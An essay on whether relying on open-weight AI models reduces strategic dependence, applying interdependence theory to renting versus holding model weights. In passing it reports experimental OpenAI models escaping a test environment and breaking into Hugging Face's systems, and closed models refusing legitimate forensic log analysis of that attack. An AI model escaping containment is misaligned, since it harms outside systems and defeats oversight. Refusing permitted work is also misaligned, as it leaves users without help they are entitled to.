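# Does Relying on Open-Weight AI Models Reduce or Increase Strategic Dependence?

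## Renting a model and holding a copy

An AI model that answers questions or writes software is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, so the weights come to hold what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Running a trained model to get answers is called inference.

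The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's, and customers pay to send requests to the model. This is called contracted access. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Hrant Kostanyan, in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), compares the two to renting and owning.

Most states, armies and companies have no leading AI developer at home, so they rely on someone abroad whether they rent a model or hold a copy. That reliance becomes strategic dependence when it gives the foreign supplier, or the government whose laws bind the supplier, power over the user's choices. Some argue that open weights free the user from the supplier, because nobody can take back a file the user already has. Others argue that open weights replace one foreign dependence with another, because the user still needs foreign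 chips and a foreign developer's next model.

The choice between closed and open-weight models also affects which country a user depends on. In December 2026 the strongest closed models are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranks Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, first among closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, leads the open-weight models but is some months behind Claude. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trails Kimi. Kostanyan works for Reflection, a company that has signed an open letter in favour of open weights, but concedes that China's lead in open-weight models raises questions of censorship and control. Kostanyan advises countries to build open-weight models of their own.

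The stakes are clearest where work cannot pause. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, describe a hypothetical army that analyses military data on a foreign company's AI cloud. They worry about leaked intelligence and remote interference. The supplier could also suspend the account in a crisis. The analysts would then lose their tool when they most needed it, and the army would have to test a replacement and clear it for secret material before using it. Rented models can be withdrawn, as two Claude models were in June 2026.

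### What a download contains

Moonshot AI published the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. The cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them as 96 files totalling 1,561 gigabytes. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, most of them stored in four bits (half a byte) each, which comes to about 1,400 gigabytes. Scaling factors and parts stored at higher precision presumably make up the rest. An organisation can copy the files to a few ordinary disks and keep the disks in a safe.

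It can also change the model by training it further on its own data, which engineers call fine-tuning. The developer cannot reach the copy. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says open-weight models come with "no undo button", and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes the same point about the missing "kill switch". Both treat this as a safety problem because nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, but it is also the main attraction for a government that fears being cut off.

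Open weights provide less than open source, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In science and software, open source traditionally means that others get the code, data and methods and can build on all of it. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, as Özcan and colleagues explain. The Kimi K3 release is fairly generous. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot released the weights, the code and some of its training tools, and described how it collected the training data, but did not release the data itself. A user who holds Kimi K3 therefore has the finished model and some of the tools used to make it. The missing data does not impair that copy, but it matters a good deal for making the next version.

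### One request, three routes

Suppose a ministry official wants a summary of a confidential report. The official's software sends the report and the instruction to a model in one request. Where the request goes determines who could stop or read it.

**A closed model on the developer's servers.** The ministry sends its request over the internet with a key that identifies its account. The developer can block the request by suspending the account, and the developer's government can order it to do so. Next, the developer's computers decrypt the text and run the model on it. At this stage, the model or its safety filters can refuse the task. Kostanyan describes a case from July 2026, when experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website that distributes open-weight models. Hugging Face's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse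 the logs of the attack. The models refused, although Hugging Face still had access to them, because their safeguards treated the forensic work as hacking. The staff then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

After the answer returns to the ministry, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these can include both the request and the answer. Eligible customers can get an exemption called zero data retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises those customers that it will not keep their content after processing and that its staff cannot review it. But OpenAI must approve the exemption and reserves the right to withdraw it from a particular customer for a particular model, with written notice.

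OpenAI lists ten regions where approved customers can have their content stored, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom. It offers to run the model inside the region only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British ministry could therefore have its records stored in Britain while the model ran elsewhere.

The supplier can change these terms. In June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic began keeping all requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. Less than three months later, it dropped this requirement for eligible customers of a newer model, Fable 5.1. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to complaints from businesses, many of them in regulated industries that could not lawfully let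 an outside company store their data. Large customers therefore have some influence, but they still had to wait for Anthropic to decide.

**An open-weight model on a foreign cloud.** Many users of open-weight models never download them and instead pay a cloud company for access to its copy. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced that Amazon's cloud division would host models from the Chinese families DeepSeek, MiniMax, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, and Google Cloud supported Kimi K3 from the day of its release. For the ministry, this looks much like the first route, because it still uses an account and a key to send requests over the internet.

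Here the model's developer no longer handles the requests. AWS promises that data stays in the customer's chosen region and that model providers do not receive it. Moonshot AI therefore cannot read the ministry's report, and it could stop the request only by enforcing its licence against the cloud company. Amazon can do both. It controls the account, and in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* it reserves the right to scan automatically for misuse and, in limited circumstances, to store or review what customers send. A European ministry that runs a Chinese model this way depends on an American company, and so on American law, for access to the model, and on a Chinese company for future versions. It can, however, keep using the same model by moving to another cloud that hosts the weights or to its own machines.

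Amazon's cloud also sells closed models, but a closed model's developer sets terms even when the model runs on another company's computers. When Claude Fable 5 arrived on Amazon's cloud in June 2026, customers had to agree that their requests and answers would go to Anthropic for 30 days, with possible human review, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Amazon has since stopped passing the data on. AWS's *Data retention* now allows Amazon to keep the content for up to 30 days and review it, because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. Anthropic also decides which customers can be exempted.

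When a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, its requests stay in-house. There is no outside account to suspend, and only the ministry's own administrators, or someone who breaks in, can read the requests. But the model may come with code as well as weights. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from vLLM, a widely used program for running models, gives a start-up command that includes a setting to let the program execute such code. That code could send data out, so a cautious ministry would inspect it first or keep the machine off the internet.

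A foreign government could not interrupt this third route by telling a company to close an account. It could block new chips, spare parts and software fixes, but those measures take longer to have an effect.

### The copy, the next version and the hardware

Renting a model and holding a copy differ in more than who handles the request, because a user depends on several things and a supplier may control one without controlling the others.

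| Arrangement | The copy in use | The next version | Hardware and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's servers | Developer can withdraw it | Developer decides whether this user may buy it | Developer or its cloud partner provides them |
| Open-weight model, foreign cloud | Cloud company can stop serving it; the user can run the same weights elsewhere | Model's developer decides whether to publish it | Cloud company provides them |
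| Open-weight model, own machines | User controls it | Model's developer decides whether to publish it | User must buy the chips and employ the staff |

Downloading the weights changes the first column a great deal but does little for the second, as the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrates. Moonshot began selling access to the new model as a service on 23 October 2026 and, in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, promised the weights by 4 November. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it on the first day by renting it from Moonshot, which was the only way to use it. The company kept its word, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. For those twelve days, a ministry with Kimi K3 on its own servers had a good model but no independent access to the better one. If Moonshot had changed its mind, or Beijing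 had forced it to withhold the weights, the ministry's copy of K3 would have worked as before but slowly become outdated.

In principle, the ministry could have made the improvement itself. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training, and anyone who holds K3's weights may train them further. But Moonshot AI says that this training covered hundreds of kinds of task and used much more computing power than the same stage of K3's training. A user that could do this would almost be an AI developer itself. For most users, fine-tuning means adapting a model to local documents or a local language, which is useful but does not keep them near the frontier.

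Ownership becomes expensive in the third column. According to vLLM, the easiest way to run Kimi K3 is on eight Nvidia B300 chips or eight AMD MI355X chips. Both companies are American. The model barely fits on one eight-chip B300 server, which leaves little memory for many users' conversations at once. With the slightly older B200, a user needs at least sixteen chips. vLLM's *Kimi K3* recommends several machines for real traffic. Suitable equipment is available on the open market, including a Dell server listed as compatible in the catalogue entry for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

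The model can also run on older chips. Hyperstack ran it on 32 Nvidia H100s, which aren't on the official list, at a rental price of $64 an hour, or about $560,000 for a year of continuous use. According to Willison, Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens (word fragments) of output for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is the same size. Ignoring the smaller charge for input, a user would have to generate more than about 6.4 million tokens an hour before renting the 32 chips was cheaper. A large ministry might generate that many during office hours, but a small one would pay more to run its own copy, mostly for the sake of independence.

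Running a copy of a model also takes people who can understand the software it depends on, fix it when it breaks and keep the system secure. At launch, for example, vLLM could offer Kimi K3 only as a ready-made software package, because it relied on several unfinished components, and the package needed a recent version of Nvidia's driver. When a user rents a model, the developer or cloud company handles all this as part of the service.

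Chips and data centres are also harder to obtain than weights. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Tanner and colleagues conclude that almost no country could supply every layer of AI itself, from minerals and energy through chips to models and trained staff. They recommend that governments identify their dependencies at each layer and spread them across several partners.

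## Theory: the immediate cost and the lasting cost of a cut-off

A customer that loses a foreign service has to go without it until it finds a replacement, which may be worse or more expensive. A ministry that lost access to a rented AI model might have no model for a few weeks and a slightly worse one for years. Scholars of international relations have debated since the 1970s how the immediate harm and the lasting harm each relate to a supplier's power. Their debate helps explain what a ministry gains by holding a copy of the model's weights.

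### Sensitivity and vulnerability

In *Power and Interdependence* (2012, first published in 1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye call the immediate cost "sensitivity" and the lasting cost "vulnerability". A country's sensitivity is how fast and how badly an event abroad hurts it while its own policies stay the same, perhaps because it has had no time to respond. Its vulnerability is what it still suffers after changing its policies, which depends on what alternatives it has and how much they cost.

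Keohane and Nye's main example is oil. When prices jumped in 1973 and 1974, Japan was more sensitive than the United States because it imported a larger share of its oil, though Americans still faced higher prices and long queues at petrol stations. But a country's import share is a poor measure of its vulnerability. They imagine two countries that each import 35% of their oil. A price rise hurts both about equally at first. If one can switch to domestic oil at moderate cost and the other cannot, the second is more vulnerable.

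A ministry that sends every AI request to one foreign model imports all of its AI and would be very sensitive to a suspended account. But its vulnerability depends on how long it would take to switch to another model and how much worse that model would be.

Keohane and Nye think that vulnerability matters more for power than sensitivity does. If a user can escape most of the harm of a cut-off by changing its policy, the threat is only of temporary trouble, and both sides know it. Their example is the Soviet purchases of American grain between 1972 and 1975, which drove up grain prices in the United States. The American economy was very sensitive to these purchases, but the American government had tolerable alternatives to selling, such as storing the grain or giving more of it away as food aid. The main Soviet alternative to buying was to slaughter livestock and eat less meat. The trade therefore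 gave the American government a bargaining tool, as long as the groups that profited from grain exports did not control its policy.

They allow an exception that matters for armies. Sensitivity can give a supplier real influence when changing policies quickly would be prohibitively costly for the user. An army that needs months to test a new model and clear it for secret material is in that position during a crisis. It may have excellent alternatives a year from now, but it has to decide this week whether to give the supplier's government what it wants.

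A ministry with its own copy of a model can keep using it after a provider suspends the ministry's account, so its sensitivity is low. Its vulnerability depends more on whether it can get the next version of the model, and new chips when its current ones wear out.

### Trade as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) had linked trade to coercion a generation earlier, drawing on Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. Hirschman argued that a state's influence over its trading partners comes from its power to interrupt the trade. The more a partner gains from trading, the poorer an interruption would make it. Hirschman therefore called gain from trade and dependence on trade "merely two aspects of the same phenomenon".

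According to the economist Barry Eichengreen (2026), Hirschman's book "sank like a stone" when it appeared but is now a foundation of geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic ties for strategic ends. Eichengreen singles out what Hirschman called the influence effect, by which a dominant state can arrange its trade so that a disruption hurts its partners more than itself.

Hirschman named three things that make trade with a particular country hard to give up: the total gain from the trade, the length and pain of the adjustment if it stops, and the strength of the groups at home that profit from it and will lobby to keep it. The second comes close to what Keohane and Nye later called sensitivity. In AI, the groups that lobby might include software companies that have built their products around one foreign model and would have to rebuild them without it.

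Hirschman counted only the part of a country's well-being that its trading partners can take away. A large gain from trade normally means deep dependence, and a very good free model is a very large gain, but trading partners cannot take away weights that the country has already downloaded. They can withhold future releases, and a user that has come to count on a better free model every few months has a lot to lose if the releases stop.

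A dominant country does not always get its way with a country that depends on it. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978), Hirschman reconsidered his early work and argued that the dependent country may make up for its weakness by caring more about the outcome. The dominant country has many other concerns, while the dependent one may devote much of its diplomacy to reducing its dependence.

### Baldwin's objection to "sensitivity"

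In *Interdependence and power*, the political scientist David Baldwin (1980) argued that only vulnerability should be called dependence. He defines dependence as the opportunity cost of breaking a relationship, meaning what the user would lose by ending it and turning to the next best option. He finds this meaning in Machiavelli, Montesquieu, Adam Smith and everyday speech. People with only one drugstore within fifty miles feel dependent on it, while people within walking distance of ten don't feel dependent on any one of them.

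Baldwin also has a more technical complaint, which starts from a passage by the economist Richard Cooper. Suppose a country buys foreign steel only because it is slightly cheaper than its own. If the foreign price rises a little, buyers will return to domestic mills and imports will collapse. Trade is highly sensitive to foreign prices here because the country can easily replace the imports, so losing them would do it little harm. High sensitivity can therefore be a sign of low dependence. Similarly, if a software company sent each request to whichever AI model was cheapest that day, its spending on any one model would vary greatly, but losing that model would hardly affect it.

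This complaint is stronger against Cooper than against Keohane and Nye. Cooper wrote about how strongly transactions respond to events abroad, while Keohane and Nye count the harm a country suffers before it adjusts. The steel buyers suffer hardly any harm, so by Keohane and Nye's definition they are not very sensitive either.

Baldwin accepts that sensitivity and vulnerability are quite different and that scholars need to tell them apart, but suggests the term "mutual sensitivity" in place of "sensitivity interdependence". Ten years after Keohane and Nye's book, their *Power and Interdependence revisited* (1987) still used both original terms. Keohane and Nye judged that slack markets for raw materials had temporarily made countries less vulnerable to supply shocks, while sensitivity in finance and trade kept growing. They also credited Hirschman with the idea that uneven dependence is a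 source of power, and cited Baldwin with approval for the view that different kinds of exchange between states should not need separate theories.

Keohane and Nye gave more attention to an objection from Harrison Wagner, who had argued that being the less dependent side is neither necessary nor sufficient for influence. It is not necessary because a weak state that cares intensely about one issue can get what it wants by making large concessions on others. It is not sufficient because the existing terms may already reflect the stronger state's bargaining power, so that if it pressed for more on one issue, it could lose more elsewhere than it gained. Keohane and Nye accepted both points but maintained that uneven dependence can still be a source of power, partly because the less dependent side loses less by making concessions. Wagner's argument suggests that a user state that hosts the supplier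 state's military bases might keep its access to a model even if it depends heavily on that model.

Baldwin's article also advises specifying on whom a state depends and for what, which is useful whichever label one prefers. "Europe depends on China for AI" is too vague to test. A European ministry with a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers depends on a Chinese developer for the next version and on American companies for chips. It needs no one's permission to keep using its present copy, unless the licence says otherwise. Baldwin also advises against saying that a state has "no alternative", because a state always has alternatives and what matters is their cost.

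A supplier can also have influence without making a threat. In Baldwin's example, Japan relies on Saudi oil and adjusts its position on the Arab-Israeli dispute without Saudi Arabia asking it to. A government that relied on a foreign AI model might likewise avoid offending the supplier state. The absence of cut-offs is therefore weak evidence that users are independent.

### Three users and one sum

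Baldwin is probably right about ordinary language, but a single word for dependence hides the timing of the costs, and timing is where renting and holding differ most. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, who apply Keohane and Nye's work to AI, treat exposure to foreigners as one cost that rises in proportion to a country's openness. A simple sum keeps the immediate and lasting costs apart:

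Total cost = (monthly loss before adjusting × months to adjust) + cost of switching + (monthly loss after adjusting × months remaining)

The first term measures sensitivity. The other two measure vulnerability because they cover the price of the best alternative and the disadvantage that remains after the user switches to it.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Three users each get a service worth 100 a month from an up-to-date foreign model.

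User A rents the model and has no fallback, meaning a second model with the hardware and staff ready to run it. When the supplier closes the account, A loses the full 100 a month for three months while it finds and tests another supplier's model. It then pays 50 to switch. The new model is a little worse, so A loses 10 a month from then on.

User B holds the weights of an open model and runs them on its own machines when its supplier stops publishing new versions. B's copy works as well as before, but other organisations move on to better models. B's loss each month is the difference between what it has and what it would have had if the releases had continued. It loses 2 in the first month, 4 in the second, 6 in the third and so on, so its losses after n months add up to n × (n + 1).

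User C starts in the same position as B. After twelve months it pays 30 to move to another supplier's open-weight model and then loses 10 a month. It pays less than A to switch because it already has suitable machines and people who know how to run them.

| Total loss after | User A: rents, then switches | User B: keeps its old copy | User C: keeps its copy, then switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 350 | 12 | 12 |
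| 12 months | 440 | 156 | 156 |
| 24 months | 560 | 600 | 306 |
| 36 months | 680 | 1,332 | 426 |

In the first month A loses fifty times as much as B. B's smaller loss is the benefit of holding a copy, and it may matter more than almost anything else to an organisation that cannot stop work. But B's monthly loss keeps growing, and from the sixth month it is larger than the 10 a month that A loses after switching. B's total loss overtakes A's in month 23, when B has lost 552 and A 550. After three years B has lost almost twice as much as A.

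C also holds a copy, but it loses less than a third as much as B over the three years, entirely because of the second supplier. Holding a copy therefore lowers a user's sensitivity, but the user's vulnerability depends mainly on whether someone else is publishing a good model that it can adopt.

The comparison slightly favors A, because A finds another supplier and B does not. If A had found no other supplier, it would have lost 100 a month for three years, or 3,600 in total, compared with B's 1,332. So with these numbers, the holder does better than the renter when both or neither can find a new supplier. It does worse only when the renter has an alternative that the holder lacks or fails to use.

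A holder might have no good open-weight alternative if only one country published good open-weight models while several sold access to closed ones. B could then rent access to a closed model, but perhaps not if it had chosen to run models on its own machines because its data was too secret to send out.

A holder might also fail to use an alternative because its losses grow slowly. A's staff notice at once that their model has gone, but B's model still works exactly as it did last month, so nothing forces B's staff to ask whether they should replace it. With these numbers, C would do best to switch after four or five months, which would reduce its three-year total to 370. It could wait as long as 22 months and still finish slightly ahead of A, but not 23.

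### Assumptions that change the ranking

The order after three years depends heavily on a few of the invented numbers. Each row of the next table changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | A after 36 months | B after 36 months | C after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 680 | 1,332 | 426 |
| A has a fallback and switches at once | 410 | 1,332 | 426 |
| A needs eleven months to switch | 1,400 | 1,332 | 426 |
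| A's replacement leaves it losing 30 a month | 1,340 | 1,332 | 426 |
| The old copy's monthly loss grows by 1 a month instead of 2 | 680 | 666 | 348 |
| The old copy's monthly loss stops growing at 20 | 680 | 630 | 420 |

A fallback is the only one of these changes that lowers the renter's own loss. If A can switch on the first day, it avoids the 300 it would have lost while searching and finishes slightly ahead of C. A well-prepared renter can therefore do better than a holder who waits a year to act. But A must keep testing the second model and paying for access to it before anything goes wrong. The fallback could be an open-weight model on A's own machines, and A would then be both renting and holding.

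Switching could realistically take eleven months for an army that has to clear each new model for secret work, or for a hospital that has to show a regulator that the replacement is safe. For such users the immediate cost is so large that B, with its ageing copy, is still slightly ahead after three years. This is the exception that Keohane and Nye allowed for, in which sensitivity alone gives a supplier real power.

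How fast a copy loses value depends on the work. A model that sorts incoming letters by subject may be nearly as useful in three years as it is today, because the letters don't get harder to sort, whereas one that looks for weaknesses in a network's defences loses value quickly if attackers have newer models. If B's monthly loss grew by 4 a month, its total would overtake A's in month 15. How quickly a copy falls behind in practice has to be measured, and the gap that matters to B is between its own old copy and the best model it could otherwise be using. The gap between the best closed and open models is only part of that.

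The example also leaves out the extra amount a small user pays to run its own copy instead of renting. If C's machines and staff cost 7 a month more than renting would, that adds 252 over three years, raising C's total to 678 and almost eliminating its advantage over A. C would also have been paying this extra amount, like an insurance premium, for as long as it held the copy before the releases stopped.

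The comparison also depends on how likely each event is. A developer might stop publishing weights for ordinary commercial reasons, without any hostility to the user. Over three years A loses about 1.6 times as much as C, so C would have the higher expected loss if an end to releases were more than 1.6 times as likely as a closed account.

All three users also have working chips throughout, either their own or a supplier's. If the supplier state blocked exports of chips and spare parts as well, B and C would have fewer machines to run their models on each time one broke down. A might avoid this by renting from a company in another country, if that company could still get chips. Counting suppliers can therefore be misleading. If two developers in different countries both need chips from a third country, that country's government could put pressure on both. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman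 have studied this kind of power, which they call weaponized interdependence.

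## Theory: who controls the points everyone must pass through

Keohane and Nye, like Hirschman before them, mostly considered pairs of countries in which one could stop trading with the other. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman studied the networks that carry money, data and goods among many countries. They argue that a few organisations handle most of the traffic, and that a state with power over those organisations can watch other countries or cut them off.

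### How hubs grow and how states use them

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A hub is a node with far more ties than most. Farrell and Newman give several reasons why hubs grow. Newcomers tend to connect where many others already have, because a service with more users is often worth more to each of them. Central organisations see more of what happens in the network and learn from it, which makes them more useful partners. Sending traffic through a centre is also cheaper because it requires fewer lines. Connecting 11,000 banks directly to one another would take about 60 million lines, while connecting each of them to a central exchange would take 11,000.

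Once nearly everyone uses a hub, no single user gains much by leaving, and a rival has to persuade many users to move together. Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman reply that finance and the internet have become more centralised over time. They add that businesses built these hubs to save money, without intending to give governments a weapon.

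A state can use a hub to cut others off from the network, which is called the chokepoint effect. It can also read what passes through the hub. This is the panopticon effect, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe every inmate. Both uses require legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub, as well as laws and agencies that can make its operators obey. Some states have jurisdiction but lack such laws and agencies.

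The history of SWIFT, the system through which banks exchange payment instructions, illustrates both effects. A group of European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 SWIFT carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions. Its headquarters are near Brussels, but it kept a duplicate of its records in Virginia.

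During the 1990s SWIFT refused to give governments its data. Farrell explained in an interview with Krugman (2026), *Henry Farrell and Abe Newman on Weaponized Interdependence*, that the US Treasury at first helped SWIFT resist the FBI, because the Treasury saw its job as protecting the financial system. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 the Treasury itself demanded the data, and SWIFT secretly supplied it. The hub and the duplicate records already existed, so the change was in the American government's willingness to use its legal powers.

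The chokepoint effect followed in 2012, when the European Union, under American pressure and itself worried about Iran's nuclear programme, required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that either government would have managed this alone. They also point out that if each had only closed its own market, Iran could have found other financial partners. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks cut off again, and SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions even though the European Union objected.

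On the internet, the United States relied mainly on the panopticon effect. About 300 cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the world's data. Under the PRISM programme, the American government could compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. It rarely tried to exclude anyone, because officials believed that an open internet served American interests and they had few legal means of making internet companies cut off other users.

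Such restraint can end quickly because the hub already exists, and the government only has to change its policy or find a suitable law. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators regarded the American order that led to the withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

### Renting from a hub

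Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, apply the theory to AI. They concede that the hub here is "a handful of products" and the cloud infrastructure that serves them, not a network like SWIFT. The difference probably matters more than they acknowledge. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, but a ministry gains little from other ministries using Claude and can change models without persuading anyone else to. In that respect, a rented model should be much easier to leave than SWIFT.

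The closed models that Woodward and Rogoyski name as the frontier (Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini) all come from American companies, so a ministry that switches from one to another still depends on the United States. Chinese open-weight models give it a way out of American jurisdiction. The United States and China would have to act together to cut off access to both groups of models, as the United States and the European Union did over SWIFT in 2012.

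Contracted access is exposed to both effects, because every request passes through the supplier's servers. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations compares American control over foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 with China's control of magnets and Iran's of the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison with Hormuz is a little strong, because ships that cannot use the strait have no comparable sea route out of the Gulf, whereas many Fable 5 users could have switched to a somewhat weaker model.

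The panopticon effect depends on what data the supplier can read and how long it keeps that data. Anthropic's rule of keeping Fable 5 customers' requests and the model's answers for 30 days is a good example because the company had a respectable reason for it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it needed the records to study and stop jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It admitted that the policy had "real costs" for its relations with customers.

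But a government may be able to demand the records that a company keeps for safety. SWIFT kept its messages to run a payment system, and the Treasury later used them to trace terrorists. AI requests could reveal more than payment messages, which name the parties and the amount. A request to summarise a confidential report, for example, contains the report itself. Thirty days of a foreign ministry's requests might show which negotiations it was preparing for and what it was willing to concede.

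None of this is evidence that an American agency has asked for Fable 5 records. Outsiders might not know if one had, since the SWIFT programme ran for years before *The New York Times* revealed it in 2006. The exemption Anthropic later offered to eligible customers of Fable 5.1 reduces the exposure, because a company cannot hand over an archive it does not have. But the text still passes through the supplier's machines, where a government with suitable powers could try to collect it.

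When an American cloud hosts a Chinese open-weight model, Washington has the power to monitor the cloud's customers and to cut them off, while Beijing has neither power. The power to cut them off is weaker than with a closed model, because customers can run the same weights elsewhere.

A copy on the ministry's own machines avoids both effects, as long as its software does not secretly send data out. The political scientist Anne-Marie Slaughter has described globalisation as a web in which many paths connect any two points. Farrell and Newman think this describes finance and the internet poorly, but it fits the spread of published weights quite well, because anyone who has the files can pass them to anyone else.

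### The hubs that remain

The same ministry still has to go through a hub to get its next model, keep its software working or replace its machines.

| Hub | What its controller could stop | What its controller could see | The user's way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download sites such as Hugging Face | Downloads of the next version | Who downloaded which model | Another site, or disks from someone who has the files |
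| Cloud hosts | Use of any copy on their machines | Requests and answers, depending on their terms | Another host, or the user's own machines |
| Software libraries and chip drivers | Security fixes, and support for the next version | Usually nothing | Keep the old software and employ people to maintain it |
| Chip makers and their suppliers | New and replacement hardware | Usually only what the user buys | Older or slower chips, or one of very few other makers |
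| Developers of leading open-weight models | The next version | Nothing about use on private machines | Another developer that still publishes |

Download sites have grown in the way Farrell and Newman describe. Developers publish models where users look for them, which draws more users to the same sites. Hugging Face is an American company, so a European ministry that downloads a Chinese model from it depends on American law allowing the download. But the site is a weak chokepoint, because the ministry needs it only once per model.

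The code of the vLLM library is public, so users can keep a copy of it, as they can with the weights. Losing access to such software may therefore be less of a danger than receiving a corrupted version. Woodward and Rogoyski describe attackers who plant malicious code in shared software repositories, from which AI agents carry it undetected into other projects. Anyone who corrupts a popular library can reach many users at once, including organisations that run everything on their own machines. This is a third way to use a hub, besides watching and blocking. Organisations could refuse all updates, but then they would miss security fixes and might be unable to run the next model, as users with old Nvidia drivers would have found with Kimi K3.

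Chips are much harder to bypass. According to *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026), only the Dutch company ASML can build the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. American pressure on Europe keeps these machines out of China, which has therefore struggled to catch up in AI. The United States can use both ASML and SWIFT although neither is American, so where a company is based is a poor guide to which government can use it. A ministry with a working server would feel a block on chips only gradually, but sooner if it wanted to serve more people or run a larger model.

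Very few developers can make the next leading model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems is in the United States and China. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year. At those rates, training would cost between 8 and 43 times as much after three years, so a country saving up to train its own frontier model would need more money the longer it waited. They warn that states which treat Chinese open weights as insurance against American pressure are exposed if Beijing changes course.

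*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) lists other things a rival can degrade, including electricity, water and the supply of skilled staff, and mentions Iran's use of drones against data centres. These are serious weaknesses for a country that runs its own models, but most are local. A power station that serves one city isn't a hub that other countries must pass through, and a rival would have to attack it rather than give an order to a company.

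Clancy and Naugle also suggest measuring a country's AI sovereignty by two shares: how much of its computing power is its own, and how many of the frontier models available to it are its own. A country that ran only Chinese open-weight models in national data centres would score 100% for computing and zero for models, while one that rented everything from abroad would score zero for both. The second share counts a downloaded foreign model the same as a rented one. That is reasonable for the next version, which a foreign developer controls in both cases, but it doesn't account for the security of a copy the country already holds.

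### Does using a chokepoint destroy it?

The best-known criticism of such coercion is that if a state keeps closing a chokepoint, others will learn to avoid it, until the state has no chokepoint left. Farrell and Newman made this point themselves in 2019. When the United States excluded the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its supply chains, the Chinese government reconsidered its reliance on foreign chips. When American pressure on SWIFT overrode European objections in 2018, Germany's foreign minister began to talk about separate European payment channels. In the interview with Krugman, Farrell added that weaponized interdependence was never a stable equilibrium unless the state using it was extremely careful.

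So the disagreement is mostly about how quickly a target can build an alternative. A threat can work for years if that takes years, and Farrell and Newman were unsure whether the European Union could do it at all. Woodward and Rogoyski see the rush to find alternative AI suppliers after June 2026 as support for the theory, and write that "Coercion invites exit". But they also think that most states could not train their own frontier models, which limits how much independence they can gain by leaving a supplier.

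The time needed to replace American technology should differ a great deal between layers of AI. A renter with suitable machines and staff could move to an open-weight model in weeks or months. Replacing American chips would take far longer, and no country has an alternative to ASML's chipmaking machines. The United States therefore risks more of its future power when it cuts off a rented model than when it blocks chips. Farrell and Newman think the greatest risk comes from allies, who rely most heavily on American hubs and are most able to build their own.

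Another criticism is that interdependence also restrains the powerful state. Nye has argued that states whose economies and information systems are entangled are less likely to launch cyberattacks, because they would damage themselves. Cutting off rented AI can also harm the supplier state. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off the two models for all its customers, including Americans, because the order covered every foreign national. But the company soon restored the wider service, so the harm to the supplier state was temporary. Entanglement gives a government a reason to hesitate, but a user would be unwise to count on that in a crisis.

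Farrell's recent work examines what happens when every power seeks its own chokepoints. In an essay that Farrell summarises in *Public Writing*, Farrell, Newman and Yeling Tan criticise officials for counting their own leverage and forgetting how others will respond. One country's attempt to make itself safe alarms the rest, who respond in kind, and all of them end up less secure. One example in the summary, which bears directly on the choice of a model, is that the Trump administration warns its allies against depending on China while it looks for ways to exploit their dependence on the United States.

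Most defensive measures make this spiral worse, because a country that builds its own chokepoint can later use it against others. Holding a copy of a model's weights, unusually, protects the holder and threatens hardly anyone. Washington might still object if many of its allies adopted Chinese models, but it would be objecting to who supplied the weights.

### Can a free gift give its maker power?

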